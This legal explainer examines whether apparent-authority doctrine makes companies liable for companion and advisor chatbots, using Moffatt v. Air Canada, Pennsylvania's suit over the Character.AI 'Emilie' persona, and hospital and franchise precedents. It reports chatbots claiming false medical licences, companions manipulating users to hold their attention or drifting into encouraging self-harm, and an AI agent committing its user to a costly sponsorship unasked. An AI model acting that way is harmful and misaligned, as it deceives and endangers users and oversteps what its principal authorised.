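# Liability When AI Products Present Themselves as Companions or Advisors

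## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Companion and advisor chatbots are AI products that present themselves as a friend, romantic partner, therapist, doctor or someone else people confide in. Some users have come to harm, and courts have begun to hear arguments over who should pay. One possible answer comes from agency law, the rules on when one person's words and acts legally count as another's. Under the rule of apparent authority, if a business leads an outsider to reasonably believe that someone acts for it, the outsider can hold the business to what that person does, even if the business never gave permission. Whether this rule applies to chatbots is unsettled, and the disputes that raise the question vary widely.

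In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could still claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline refused the refund because its policy did not allow claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02.

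The other dispute concerns "Emilie", a character on Character.AI, a website where people chat with invented personalities. A Pennsylvania state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and picked Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He typed that he had been feeling sad, empty and tired. Emilie's replies brought up depression, offered an assessment, and claimed a Pennsylvania medical licence, giving an invalid number. The Pennsylvania Department of State sued Character Technologies, the company behind the site, in its *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) to stop what it calls the unlawful practice of medicine.

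The question is who is liable for each chatbot. Air Canada's case looks easy because the website, the fares and the customer were all the airline's. Emilie's case is harder because no clinic employs her, she appears on a site where users have created more than 18 million characters, and the petition does not identify who created her.

### Principal, agent and third party

If a shop owner hires an assistant to work the till, and the assistant promises a customer 20% off a coat, the owner is the principal, the person for whom someone else acts. The assistant is the agent, and the customer is the third party, the outsider who deals with the principal through the agent.

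The standard American definition comes from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of the case law that courts often follow. Agency arises when the principal shows assent to the agent acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The relationship is fiduciary, meaning the agent owes the principal loyalty. It doesn't need a written contract, since the consent can be informal or implied (Kleinberger, 2011, *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency*). The agent gains power to affect the principal's legal relations (DeMott and Tan, 2025), so when the assistant sells a coat, the sale legally counts as the owner's.

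That power is called authority. An agent has actual authority when she reasonably believes, from what the principal has told or shown her, that the principal wants her to do what she is doing. If the owner told the assistant that she could take up to 20% off, the discount binds the owner. If the owner had capped discounts at 10%, the assistant had no actual authority for the promise. The customer would then have to argue that the assistant had apparent authority, pointing to the till, the name badge, and the owner's habit of leaving her in charge.

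An owner may have to answer for more than promises. If the assistant carelessly drops a box on a customer's head, the owner is vicariously liable, which means that the owner pays for a wrong the assistant committed on the job, however well the owner chose and trained her. If the box instead fell because the owner had ignored a loose shelf for months, the owner is directly liable, because the carelessness was the owner's own. An injured customer can plead both kinds of liability.

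Vicarious liability holds one party responsible for a wrong that another committed. How strictly courts should require proof of that underlying wrong is disputed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has urged Pennsylvania's highest court to overturn a $207 million malpractice verdict, arguing that the jury found no individual hospital employee negligent, as Law360 reported in *Pa. Justices Urged To Toss $207M UPenn Med Mal Verdict*. The requirement is harder to meet with a chatbot, because software is not a legal person and cannot be careless in the way a nurse can, so the claimant has to explain who committed the wrong.

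The word "agent" also has two other uses that cause confusion. Engineers call a program an agent when it carries out tasks by itself, whoever it works for. *Regulating AI Companions*, in The Regulatory Review, lists autonomous agents that act on behalf of users among the legal categories scholars have proposed for companion chatbots. In the relationship at issue here, the chatbot instead acts for the company, and the user is the outsider.

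### How a persona is made

A persona is the character, role or profession that an AI product presents to its user. The product runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on a vast quantity of text to predict which words are likely to come next. The model has no settled identity by itself, so someone writes instructions in ordinary language that give it a steady character, with a name, a job, a manner of speaking and perhaps a shared past with the user. Each time the user sends a message, the software gives the model these instructions and the conversation so far, and the model generates a reply that fits. With different instructions, the same model would play a different character, such as a tax adviser.

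Writing a doctor character can take very little effort. White (2026) tested companion sites other than Character.AI for *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, an article for the news organisation Spotlight PA. White used a site's ready-made doctor if it had one, and otherwise typed a description from which the site generated one. Chatbots on five sites, including Replika and Nomi.AI, gave a false Pennsylvania licence number when asked.

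Emilie's licence number probably came about in the same way. Somebody wrote the words "Doctor of psychiatry", and the model quite possibly generated the number itself. When a model plays a psychiatrist and a patient asks about her licence, it will tend to produce the answer a licensed psychiatrist would give, including a number. A persona is therefore partly written in advance and partly generated during the conversation, and a lawsuit may depend on a sentence that no person had seen before the user read it.

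Other features make the character more convincing. The software can store facts from earlier conversations and feed them back to the model, so that the character seems to remember. The character can also have a voice, a face or an animated body. *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report by Public Citizen, an American consumer-advocacy group that considers these products unsafe, describes apps that bring up past conversations to hold a user's attention and send notices claiming that the companion is lonely. Ani, an animated woman in the Grok app made by Elon Musk's company xAI, opened conversations by inviting the user to sit down and take her hands.

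Some companies also market their AI products as if they were alive or had feelings. Character.AI advertised "AI that feels alive", and one of its advertisements presented several characters as real people working in an office. Replika's website offers "The AI companion who cares." Public Citizen, which collected these slogans, is a campaigning organisation and reads the evidence on harm accordingly, but the slogans are the companies' own. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) calls the general aim "designing for believability", meaning that the designer wants users to suspend their disbelief about whether the companion has feelings and desires. The paper lists this as a possible cause of harm, but has not tested that hypothesis.

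### Three kinds of product

Who supplies these layers varies from product to product, and the legal arguments vary with it.

A service bot, such as the one Air Canada used, answers questions about a company's business under the company's own name. It has little persona, often no more than a chat window with a logo, but its link to the company is very clear. A customer who asks an airline's chatbot about fares takes the answer as the airline's.

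With a company-made companion, the firm designs the character and sells the relationship. Examples are xAI's Ani and Lovey-Dovey, an app from the Japanese firm TainAI that promises "heartfelt advice" along with romantic chat. The persona is elaborate, and its link to the company is faint. A man who thinks of Ani as his girlfriend does not think of her as xAI's representative, so a doctrine about people who seem to act for somebody else fits these products awkwardly.

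A member of the public makes up the name and role of a user-written character, and the platform supplies everything else. The person who writes a character may not be the person who later confides in it, and the company neither hires nor instructs the writer. Character.AI, one such platform, has over 20 million monthly users, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State, and charges $9.99 a month for a premium version.

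Real products don't always fit one of these categories. A company provides the companion Replika, but its users shape it. Google's general chatbot, Gemini, offers "Gems", including a career coach, which Google markets as custom experts. Two firms may also be responsible for one persona, with a developer building the model and a deployer offering it to users. According to Pennsylvania, Character Technologies is both.

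General assistants such as ChatGPT are the largest complication. Their makers offer them for all sorts of work, but people also confide in them. Knox and colleagues count any AI system that provides companionship as a companion, whatever its designer intended, and by that definition ChatGPT is a companion for some of its users. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users who had grown attached to the old model protested, and the company restored it for paying customers.

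### How many people use AI this way

In a study published in November 2026, the polling firm Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between 28 May and 21 August. Gault (2026) reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, though the researchers could not tell which came first.

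These percentages call for some caution because the researchers used non-random online samples in 14 of the 16 countries, according to *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026), a local news report. The report also lists a Pinterest fund as a supporter of the study. Only about 20% of respondents in the United States, Canada and Britain used AI daily, compared with almost 40% in Brazil, so the companion figure for young Americans may well be below a third.

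American estimates of how many people use AI for companionship or advice vary widely, mostly because the surveys measure different things. In a 2025 survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion, but only about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships, according to a summary by CHC, a Californian provider of children's mental-health services. *AI as a secret confidant* (O'Sullivan, 2026) cites Pew Research Center findings that 10% of adults turn to chatbots for emotional support or advice, including 20% of those under 30, and that 4% of adults turn to them for company. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University reached a much higher figure, 27% of adult internet users, by counting social, emotional and personal uses of any kind.

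The Elon researchers then questioned 1,000 of these users in May 2026. About 59% preferred talking with friends or family, and 11% preferred the AI, according to Elon University's announcement, *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*. But 46% placed complete trust or a lot of trust in the advice they received, according to Shimabukuro's (2026) review of the survey. More important for the law, 83% of the group had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and 8% had used Character.AI, according to the same review. Teenagers may well differ, but adults seem to do most of their confiding in general assistants, whose makers did not present them as romantic partners or psychiatrists. A rule that depends on how a company presented its product to the public would be harder to apply to these assistants.

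Similarly, nearly half of the 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 whom Ipsos BVA surveyed in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot, according to The Express Tribune's *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows*.

### A wrong price and a death

A company presents an AI persona to the public, and a user relies on what the persona appears to be and is harmed. The legal question is whether the company is liable as it would be for a human it had presented in the same role.

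A user's claim is more likely to depend on a belief that the company stands behind what the persona tells people, or that a "doctor" on a company's site has some real medical competence behind it. Evidence for one of these beliefs is not evidence for the other. Users rarely need to have mistaken the software for a person. In Moffatt's case, both sides accepted, at least implicitly, that the chatbot was not an employee.

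The harm matters as much as the belief. Moffatt acted on the chatbot's statement and paid C$1,630.36 for flights that should have cost C$979.48 at the bereavement rate. The damages were the difference, C$650.88.

Public Citizen describes the deaths of two teenagers whose families sued for wrongful death. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of attachment to a Character.AI character. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, some of them about ending his life. The families have to show that someone broke a legal duty and that the breach caused the death, which is different from asking a court to enforce a promise or correct a price. Agency law doesn't establish either point. If a human employee had written the same messages, a court would still have to decide whether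 they were wrongful and whether they caused the death before it mattered who the employer was.

Advisor personas fall somewhere in between. If a patient stopped taking medication because Emilie advised it, the patient would have relied on a statement, as Moffatt did, but the loss would be a bodily injury. Pennsylvania's petition does not test that situation, because it seeks an order to stop the conduct under a statute that requires no proof that anyone was hurt.

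## How the law binds a business to an agent's appearance

Customers have long dealt with clerks, salesmen and doctors whose contracts they never saw, so courts had to decide what a business owes to people who rely on appearances. Barnes (2021) places the rise of apparent authority in the nineteenth century and cites an 1891 article by Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., later a Supreme Court justice. Holmes attributed the rule to the principal's own conduct, writing that when someone employs an agent, "the public understand him to have given the agent certain powers."

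The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency is now the standard statement of the rule. It replaced the Restatement (Second) of 1958, which courts were still using when they decided the leading hospital and franchise cases. State courts can depart from either.

### The elements of apparent authority

Under section 2.03, a person has apparent authority if an outsider reasonably believes that they may act for the principal, and if that belief is traceable to the principal's words or conduct. The shop assistant who exceeded her discount cap has apparent authority if assistants in such shops commonly give discounts of that size, because the owner put her behind the till and the customer didn't know about the cap. The owner then has to honour the price.

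The rule covers "an agent or other actor", so the person need not be a real agent. In *Cefaratti v. Aranow* (2016), the Connecticut Supreme Court relied on the Institute's comment that the definition doesn't presuppose any present or past agency relationship. Someone who never worked for the shop can have apparent authority if the owner made it look as though they could act for the shop. Whether software can fill this role is disputed, and Kleinberger's textbook states that a computer program cannot be an agent.

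A manifestation can be words or conduct, and the owner need not speak to the customer. Giving somebody a job title, a uniform or a desk at the front of the shop is enough if people commonly infer authority from it. Carelessness can also be enough. The South Dakota Legislature's *Ostensible authority defined*, a statute that uses an older name for apparent authority, includes authority that a principal "by want of ordinary care, causes or allows" an outsider to believe the agent has.

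H2O's *Apparent Authority* (2025), part of an open online casebook, points out that apparent authority depends on the outsider's belief, not the agent's. The customer must actually believe that the assistant has authority, and that belief must be reasonable. The customer has no claim if she knew about the cap, or if the assistant offered to sell her the building. Under section 3.11, firing the assistant doesn't by itself end her apparent authority, which lasts until customers can no longer reasonably think she works there.

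### Agents cannot create their own authority

If a stranger outside a shop tells a customer that he is the manager and takes a deposit, the owner isn't liable, however convincing the stranger is. Nothing the owner did led the customer to believe him. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent." New York courts apply the same rule to contracts. An appeals court there threw out a $55,000 award because the claimant hadn't shown that the defendant's own words or conduct made its supposed representative look authorised.

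The rule can defeat a claim even when the agent works for the principal. In *Cefaratti*, the Connecticut Supreme Court recounted its 1941 decision about a country club whose parking attendants wore green uniforms and whose watchman wore a blue one. A member asked the watchman whether he could drive and offered him a tip to fetch his car. The watchman drove the car into nearby water and drowned. The member's insurer sued the club and lost because the club had never presented its watchman as someone who parked cars. The member's question also counted against the claim, since it suggested that he had made a private bargain with the watchman.

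In the 1941 case, however, the insurer could also have won by proving that the club knowingly let the watchman act as if he had the authority. An agent's own claims therefore matter once the principal knows about them and lets them stand. Emilie gave the Pennsylvania investigator a licence number, but that alone proved nothing about what Character Technologies had represented. A claimant would have to point to the company's conduct, which could include what it knew and tolerated.

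### Estoppel and liability for wrongs

Section 2.05 deals with principals who made no manifestation but should have spoken up. Lawyers call this estoppel because the law stops people from denying what they let others believe. Suppose the stranger takes deposits outside the shop for a week while the owner watches through the window. The owner knows that customers take the stranger for staff and may pay him, but does nothing reasonable to warn them. A customer who pays can recover from the owner. She could also recover if the owner had carelessly caused the mistake, for instance by leaving badges and order books lying around. Unlike section 2.03, section 2.05 requires her to have changed her position to her detriment.

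Ordinary employer liability under section 7.07 doesn't depend on appearances, so the employer is liable even if the injured person had never heard of the firm. But the section covers only employees, meaning agents whose manner of working the principal controls or has the right to control. It also excludes conduct that the employee didn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Geistfeld (2024) shows how harsh this "motive test" can be. Under it, victims of sexual assault at work almost never recover from the employer, whether or not the job created the opportunity. Courts and scholars have proposed alternatives, but these have largely failed to catch on.

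Under Section 7.08, a principal is liable for a wrong that someone commits while dealing with outsiders on the principal's apparent behalf, if the apparently authorised acts constitute the wrong or help to hide it. This applies even if the wrongdoer is not an employee and acts for his own benefit. In an example from H2O's *Tort Liability* (2025), a bike seller tells customers that a helper will assist with the sale, and the helper falsely says that the bike is made of pure vibranium, a fictional metal. The seller is liable for the helper's fraud.

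This section best fits wrongs that people commit by communicating, such as fraud, misleading statements that cost someone money, and defamation. These wrongs work because the listener thinks the speaker has the principal's backing. A customer injured when an assistant drops a box on their head would rely on section 7.07 instead, because the assistant's apparent authority did not cause the injury.

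### When the agent acts for himself

The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) is the best-known decision on agents who abuse their position. Hydrolevel sold a safety device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. Unlike the one made by the dominant firm, McDonnell & Miller, Hydrolevel's device had a time delay. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won over an important customer.

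John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, then met T. R. Hardin. Both men held unpaid posts in the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), whose boiler code 46 states had adopted. Hardin chaired the subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code, and James was its vice-chairman. They drafted a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. ASME's staff, following its routine, passed the letter to Hardin, who wrote the reply. A full-time ASME employee signed the reply on the society's stationery without checking it. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code.

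ASME argued that it should be liable only if it had ratified the scheme (approved it afterwards) or if the men had meant to benefit it. The majority rejected both conditions. Customers believed the reply because of ASME's reputation, and the damage was the same whatever Hardin's motives. Requiring ratification would also have rewarded ASME for staying ignorant of what its volunteers did.

Only five justices accepted this reasoning. Chief Justice Burger agreed with the result because the jury had found ratification, and saw no need for a general rule. Justice Powell, dissenting with two others, objected that no court had applied apparent authority in an antitrust case, where the law triples the damages, and that a nonprofit society had gained nothing from the fraud. Neither objection would much help a company that charges for companions and faces a claim for ordinary compensation. Still, *Hydrolevel*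 is a ruling on federal antitrust law, so a state court hearing an injury claim may treat it as persuasive but doesn't have to follow it.

### Apparent agency and physical injury

Section 267 of the 1958 Restatement dealt with bodily harm more directly. If a business represents someone as its agent, and this leads an outsider to justifiably rely on that person's care or skill, the business is liable for harm caused by the lack of it. Courts usually call this apparent agency. Strictly speaking, apparent authority extends a real agent's powers, while apparent agency treats someone who was never an agent as one. Many courts use the terms interchangeably, and the Connecticut Supreme Court observed that section 2.03 now covers both.

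Many of the cases concern emergency rooms, where the doctors often work for themselves or for an outside firm. On 8 April 1981 Jack Gilbert felt pain in his chest and left arm, and an ambulance took him to Sycamore Municipal Hospital in Illinois. He asked for a Dr Stromberg, who was not on call, so a nurse telephoned Dr Frank, who was covering the emergency room and had never met Gilbert. Frank's tests showed no sign of heart disease, so he prescribed pain medication and sent Gilbert home. Gilbert died of a heart attack that evening. The hospital paid Frank no salary and regarded him as an independent contractor, but it didn't tell emergency patients this. The consent form Gilbert signed promised treatment by "physicians and employees of the hospital."

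In *Gilbert v. Sycamore Municipal Hospital* (1993), the Illinois Supreme Court reversed two lower courts that had ruled for the hospital without a trial. It adopted a test from Wisconsin, under which the claimant must show that the hospital or its agent acted in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think the doctor worked for the hospital. If the doctor's own acts created that appearance, the claimant must also show that the hospital knew about them and went along with them. Finally, the patient must have relied on the appearance with ordinary care.

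The Illinois court made these elements fairly easy to prove. A hospital holds its doctors out as staff just by offering emergency care without telling patients that independent contractors provide it. A patient relies on that appearance by looking to the hospital for care rather than to a particular doctor. The hospital is not liable if the patient knew, or should have known, that the doctor was an independent contractor. The court sent the case back without finding the hospital liable, because reasonable people could disagree about the evidence.

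A Texas court reached the opposite result on similar facts. In March 1990, a brown recluse spider bit Rhea Sampson, and emergency doctors at a San Antonio hospital twice treated her and sent her home. About fourteen hours after the second visit, she was in intensive care at another hospital with septic shock. This hospital had posted signs stating that its emergency doctors were independent contractors, and Sampson had signed forms saying the same on both visits. She testified that she hadn't read the forms or seen the signs, hadn't chosen the doctor, and had believed throughout that a hospital employee was treating her.

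In *Baptist Memorial Hospital System v. Sampson* (1998), the Texas Supreme Court ruled against a patient who tried to hold a hospital liable for the alleged malpractice of an emergency-room doctor she believed was its employee. The court reasoned that even a reasonable belief must come from something the hospital did, and this hospital had done nothing to encourage the mistake and had made reasonable efforts to correct it. A lower court had suggested that no sign or form could ever protect a hospital, and had encouraged making hospitals responsible for all emergency-room malpractice. The Texas Supreme Court refused, noting that patients could still sue the doctor, or sue the hospital for its own carelessness.

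Sampson and Gilbert both accepted the doctor the hospital supplied, and probably neither thought much about employment contracts. The cases differ in their paperwork. Sampson's claim failed because of her forms, even though she hadn't read them. The Texas judges considered what the hospital had communicated rather than what she had taken in.

### A sapphire in a Big Mac

Joni Miller bit into a sapphire in a Big Mac at a McDonald's in Tigard, Oregon. A franchisee, 3K Restaurants, ran the restaurant under an agreement with McDonald's stating that 3K was not its agent. Miller did not know this. She saw the McDonald's name, the uniforms and the usual menu. 3K said a sign near the counter named the owners, but Miller did not notice one.

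In *Miller v. McDonald's Corp* (1997), the Oregon Court of Appeals let Miller take McDonald's to a jury over the conduct of its franchisee, 3K, on two grounds. One was actual agency, since McDonald's set 3K's food-handling rules, sent inspectors, and could end the franchise. The other was apparent agency. McDonald's required its franchisees to look alike so that the public would see them as a single system, and a jury could find that McDonald's had thereby held 3K out as its agent.

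McDonald's replied that Miller had to prove she chose the restaurant because she thought the corporation ran it, and that she had shown only that she trusted the brand. The Oregon Court of Appeals called part of this argument "at best, disingenuous", because McDonald's own insistence on uniformity made franchised and company-owned restaurants hard to tell apart. The court found that her reliance on McDonald's general reputation was enough to send the case to a jury.

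Other courts have been less willing to hold a company liable because of its branding. *Miller* discusses a 1986 Alabama decision in which a petrol station's Shell signs and uniforms were not enough, partly because the judges thought everyone knew that independent dealers use them. Oregon's highest court later held in *Eads v. Borman*, as summarised by Willamette University (2012), that the Willamette Spinal Center's name on a building did not make it liable for a surgeon who leased office space there and injured a patient. The patient needed to reasonably believe that the centre itself provided medical care and did not merely house doctors who did. A platform hosting characters written by its users would presumably argue that it, like the centre, only provides space for others.

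### How much reliance the states require

Most states now allow apparent agency claims against hospitals. In *Popovich v. Allina Health System* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court listed supporting decisions from 33 other states and found Colorado's position unclear. Virginia's courts refuse to apply the doctrine. Courts disagree more over what the patient must prove about her own reasoning.

Minnesota has a lenient test for when a hospital is liable for the negligence of independent doctors. The hospital must have held itself out as a provider of emergency care, and the patient must have looked to the hospital rather than a specific doctor for care and relied on it to choose the staff. The Ohio Supreme Court set a similar test in *Clark v. Southview Hosp. & Family Health Ctr* (1994), which a patient fails if she had notice that the doctors were independent. Patients in these states don't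 have to show that they would have gone elsewhere had they known this. Someone who arrives by ambulance could hardly ever show that, so the doctrine would rarely apply in emergency rooms if courts strictly required it.

In Texas, the patient must have justifiably relied on the representation that the doctor is the hospital's agent. Connecticut's test depends on who chose the doctor, according to the law firm Pullman & Comley's *Week of June 6, 2016* (2016). If the hospital chose, the court assumes reliance unless the hospital gave a warning. If the patient chose, she has to prove that she would not have accepted the treatment if she had known that the doctor was independent.

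Lisa Cefaratti was in a harder position than Gilbert because she had picked her surgeon after concluding that he was considered the best in the state for her operation. He allegedly left a sponge in her abdomen. The Connecticut Supreme Court sent her case back to the trial court so that she could try to meet the new test. A user who picks one character out of millions because of its description looks more like Cefaratti than like Gilbert.

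Illinois has not fully settled whether patients must prove reliance. *Hospital Vicarious Liability for Negligence by Independent Contractor Physicians* reports that after *Gilbert* some of the state's courts assumed reliance, while others demanded proof that it worked to the patient's detriment. The Illinois Supreme Court has also limited whose acts can make a hospital liable through apparent agency. In *Yarbrough v. Northwestern Memorial Hospital* (2017), a patient sued a hospital over treatment at an independent community clinic that the hospital supported with money, technology and strategic help. The court ruled 4–3 for the hospital, the Illinois State Bar Association reported.

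### Why the law has this rule

The traditional reason for binding a business to an agent's appearance is commercial. If customers had to check every agent's instructions with the principal, agents would be nearly useless, which would hurt principals along with everyone else. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this reasoning to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), whose advice on its codes would not have been effective if industry could not trust the people who gave it.

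Courts also appeal to fairness. They reason that when neither of two parties committed the wrong, the one that created the false impression should pay. The Connecticut Supreme Court quoted one of its own contract cases from 1905: "the author of the error must bear it." In hospital cases, judges add that the business profits from the impression. The Illinois Supreme Court pointed to the large sums that hospitals spend on advertising themselves as full-service providers. Another reason for holding the business liable is that the injured person can collect from it if the agent has no money or has disappeared.

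The argument from prevention is that the principal can often stop the mistake more easily than anyone else. In *Agency Law and Contract Formation*, Rasmusen (2001) builds on this idea to give an economic account of the doctrine, in which the loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it at the least cost. Usually that is the principal, who selects the agent and knows the limits on the agent's power. But it can also be the outsider, for example when a customer could easily have checked those limits.

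One serious objection from hospitals is that they can't prevent the errors of doctors they don't control. The Minnesota Supreme Court answered that control is irrelevant to apparent authority, which depends on appearances, and that hospitals have some influence anyway. They can set policies, monitor the quality of care, and use their contracts with doctors to decide who pays for a mistake, none of which an emergency patient can do. The court also cited research showing that malpractice claims fell nationally while more courts were adopting the doctrine. That evidence is weak, because many things affect the number of claims and a national trend can't isolate the doctrine's effect.

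### What a claimant would have to prove

Under these rules, a person who sues a company over an AI persona would need to establish the following points:

1. The persona counts as an agent or "other actor" for legal purposes, or else the law treats its words as the company's own.
2. The company, through its words, its conduct or its knowing silence, made it appear that the persona spoke or acted for it.
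3. The user believed this because of what the company did, and not only because of what the persona claimed about itself.
4. A sensible person in the user's position would have believed it too, given any warnings on the product.
5. The user relied on that belief to the degree that the state's law requires.
6. The persona's words or acts would have been a legal wrong if a human in the same apparent role had committed them.
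7. That wrong caused an injury for which the law awards compensation.

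## Whether software can be an agent at all

One objection to applying apparent authority to chatbots is that agency is a relationship between two persons, and a program isn't a person. If a chatbot can't be an agent, the company can't be its principal, and apparent authority may not apply, however the company presented the chatbot.

A hypothetical case shows why it matters whether software can be an agent. A company designs a companion called Clara and advertises her as a warm friend who used to be a nurse. Dan, a subscriber, writes that his epilepsy tablets make him tired. Clara replies that he can safely stop taking them for a week, and promises that the company will refund his subscription if he feels no better. Dan stops, has a seizure and breaks his arm, and the company refuses the refund. Nobody at the company had seen the reply. If the company had employed a human nurse to write to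 Dan, it would be liable for her careless advice and probably bound by her promise.

### Why the Restatement excludes programs

Under section 1.04 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, a "person" is a human being, a government body, or an organisation or other entity that can hold rights and owe duties. Under the official comment, computer programs can be neither principals nor agents. The comment classes programs "at present" as instrumentalities of the people who use them, so the law treats a program's actions as its user's.

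The comment treats animals the same way. *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* (Seng and Tan, 2021) recounts its example of an owner who trains his dog to fetch beer from a local shop and pays later. The owner owes the shop for the beer, but the dog isn't his agent. A child can be an agent, though. If a parent lets a child shop online, the child's order can bind the parent, but the computer isn't the parent's agent "because it is not a person." An agent therefore needs legal status, but it needs little intelligence and needn't be able to make binding contracts for itself.

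*Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* (Powell, 2020) traces the exclusion of software partly to a 2000 article, which argued that a program owes no duties, has no will or interests of its own, and can't be sued. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (Atkinson, 2025) adds that agency requires consent, which a bot without consciousness can't give. Powell thinks the exclusion fits simple programs that follow fixed rules, but reads the phrase "at present" as leaving room for systems that respond to situations nobody planned for. The official comments to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law on electronic contracts, call an "electronic agent" a tool, but add that courts might read the term differently if programs became able to rewrite their own instructions.

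Seng and Tan argued in 2021 that no system had real autonomy, partly because none could handle an arbitrarily wide range of new tasks. That argument is weaker now. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it negotiated with a businessman and agreed to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs. Seng and Tan's other argument doesn't depend on what software can do. A legal person needs some means of meeting its obligations, and companies have share capital that outsiders can check. A program owns nothing, so calling it an agent would not give a claimant anyone new to collect from.

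### The missing second person

Software's legal status matters most in injury claims, because vicarious liability requires a wrong committed by a person other than the defendant. Seng and Tan conclude that a claimant would have to prove that the software was a legal person and had itself committed the wrong. Unlike a nurse, who owes her patient a duty of care, Clara has no legal duties to breach. On a strict reading, Dan therefore can't use section 7.07, which covers wrongs by employees, or section 7.08, which covers wrongs by people with apparent authority.

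The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI Harms under the Private Law of England and Wales* (2026) is a non-binding statement by leading practitioners and academics. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Taskforce reasons that AI systems cannot be liable because they have no legal personality, so responsibility has to fall on people and companies. The Taskforce thinks English law can generally handle this without a new regime for AI.

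Agency law also doesn't help when a system goes beyond any authority it had. If a shop assistant offers to sell a customer the building, the owner isn't bound, but the customer may be able to sue the assistant, because someone who deals on another's behalf implicitly promises that they have the power to do so (the warranty of authority). Seng and Tan point out that software can't make this promise, and nobody could enforce it against a program. Letting the customer sue the software's owner instead would make the owner both principal and agent, and letting the customer sue the developer would make developers agents for everyone who uses their programs. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA, 2026) convened a group of lawyers who discussed this problem, including where the loss should fall when AI agents deviate from their instructions despite safeguards. The group reached no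 firm conclusions, according to Solicitors Journal's *Who Is Liable When Agentic AI Causes Loss*.

It would be strange if a company could avoid liability by replacing a nurse with a program. Dalley, in *A Theory of Agency Law* (2011), argues that agency law exists partly to stop principals from escaping the consequences of their choices by acting through others. Several scholars have looked for a way to serve that purpose when a principal acts through software.

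### Treating software as an agent anyway

Claimants might argue from the Restatement's wording that a program can have apparent authority without being an agent. Section 2.03 allows "an agent or other actor" to have apparent authority, while the comment that excludes programs mentions only principals and agents. Consent also matters less, since an impostor can have apparent authority without having agreed to act for anyone.

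However, under section 3.05, "any person" may have the power to affect someone else's legal relations, which suggests that the "other actor" is also a person. DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, quotes the phrase shortly after explaining that a program can't be an agent, and applies it to a man who misused a company email address. She was the Restatement's Reporter, responsible for drafting it. The narrower reading is therefore more likely to be right. Even the wider reading would help Dan only with his refund, because he would still need to find a legal wrong behind the seizure.

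Samir Chopra and Laurence White go further in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), proposing that a program could have authority to make contracts for its operator without being a legal person. They argue that a program, like a child, can bind someone else to a contract without being able to bind itself. They also think agency assigns losses from mistakes to the right party. In their example, an eBay user tells bidding software the highest price he will pay. If he types the wrong figure, he should bear the loss, but if the software malfunctions, eBay should ultimately pay because it has the most control. Treating the software as merely the user's tool, they object, would make him primarily liable for both mistakes.

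Seng and Tan reply that this example involves several programs. The buyer and the seller each use one, and eBay uses another to run the auction. Each party is responsible for its own instructions, and eBay is responsible for malfunctions because it developed and operates all the software. This answers the objection, but only after someone has worked out whose tool each program is.

Powell would go further than Chopra and White and recognise autonomous systems as persons, either directly or by putting them in control of a limited liability company with no human members. Dan might be worse off, because the company behind Clara could then blame a separate legal person for the advice, and that person might have no money.

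In *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), Lior avoids the question of personhood by comparing AI with a human agent, whose employer is liable for the harm the agent causes. Lior prefers this comparison to one with a product, an animal or an "electronic person". It could help Dan because an employer is liable for a nurse's carelessness even if it chose and trained her well. A court would still have to decide what counts as carelessness in a program, perhaps by asking what a careful nurse would have written.

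The analogy could also bring in the employer's defences. An employer usually isn't liable when an employee goes off on a "frolic", an outing of her own unrelated to the job. Yao applies this idea to a companion chatbot that drifts into encouraging self-harm without being asked. Yao puts the user in the employer's place, free of blame, and holds the developer liable for a defective product. But if the company were in the employer's place, the same idea could excuse the company. Section 7.07 makes the defence depend partly on what the employee intended, which is hard to apply to software. DeMott rejects the comparison altogether because she sees a malfunctioning program as being like a broken fax machine, even when it fails in unexpected ways.

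### Agency as a lens or a design guide

Some recent work uses agency law without claiming that software is an agent in the legal sense. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) combines it with the economics of delegation to analyse problems such as an AI agent knowing more than its user or having too much discretion. In one of Kolt's examples, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, without specifying which methods are acceptable or when the agent should ask permission. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and penalties will work on systems that act very fast and make decisions people can't interpret.

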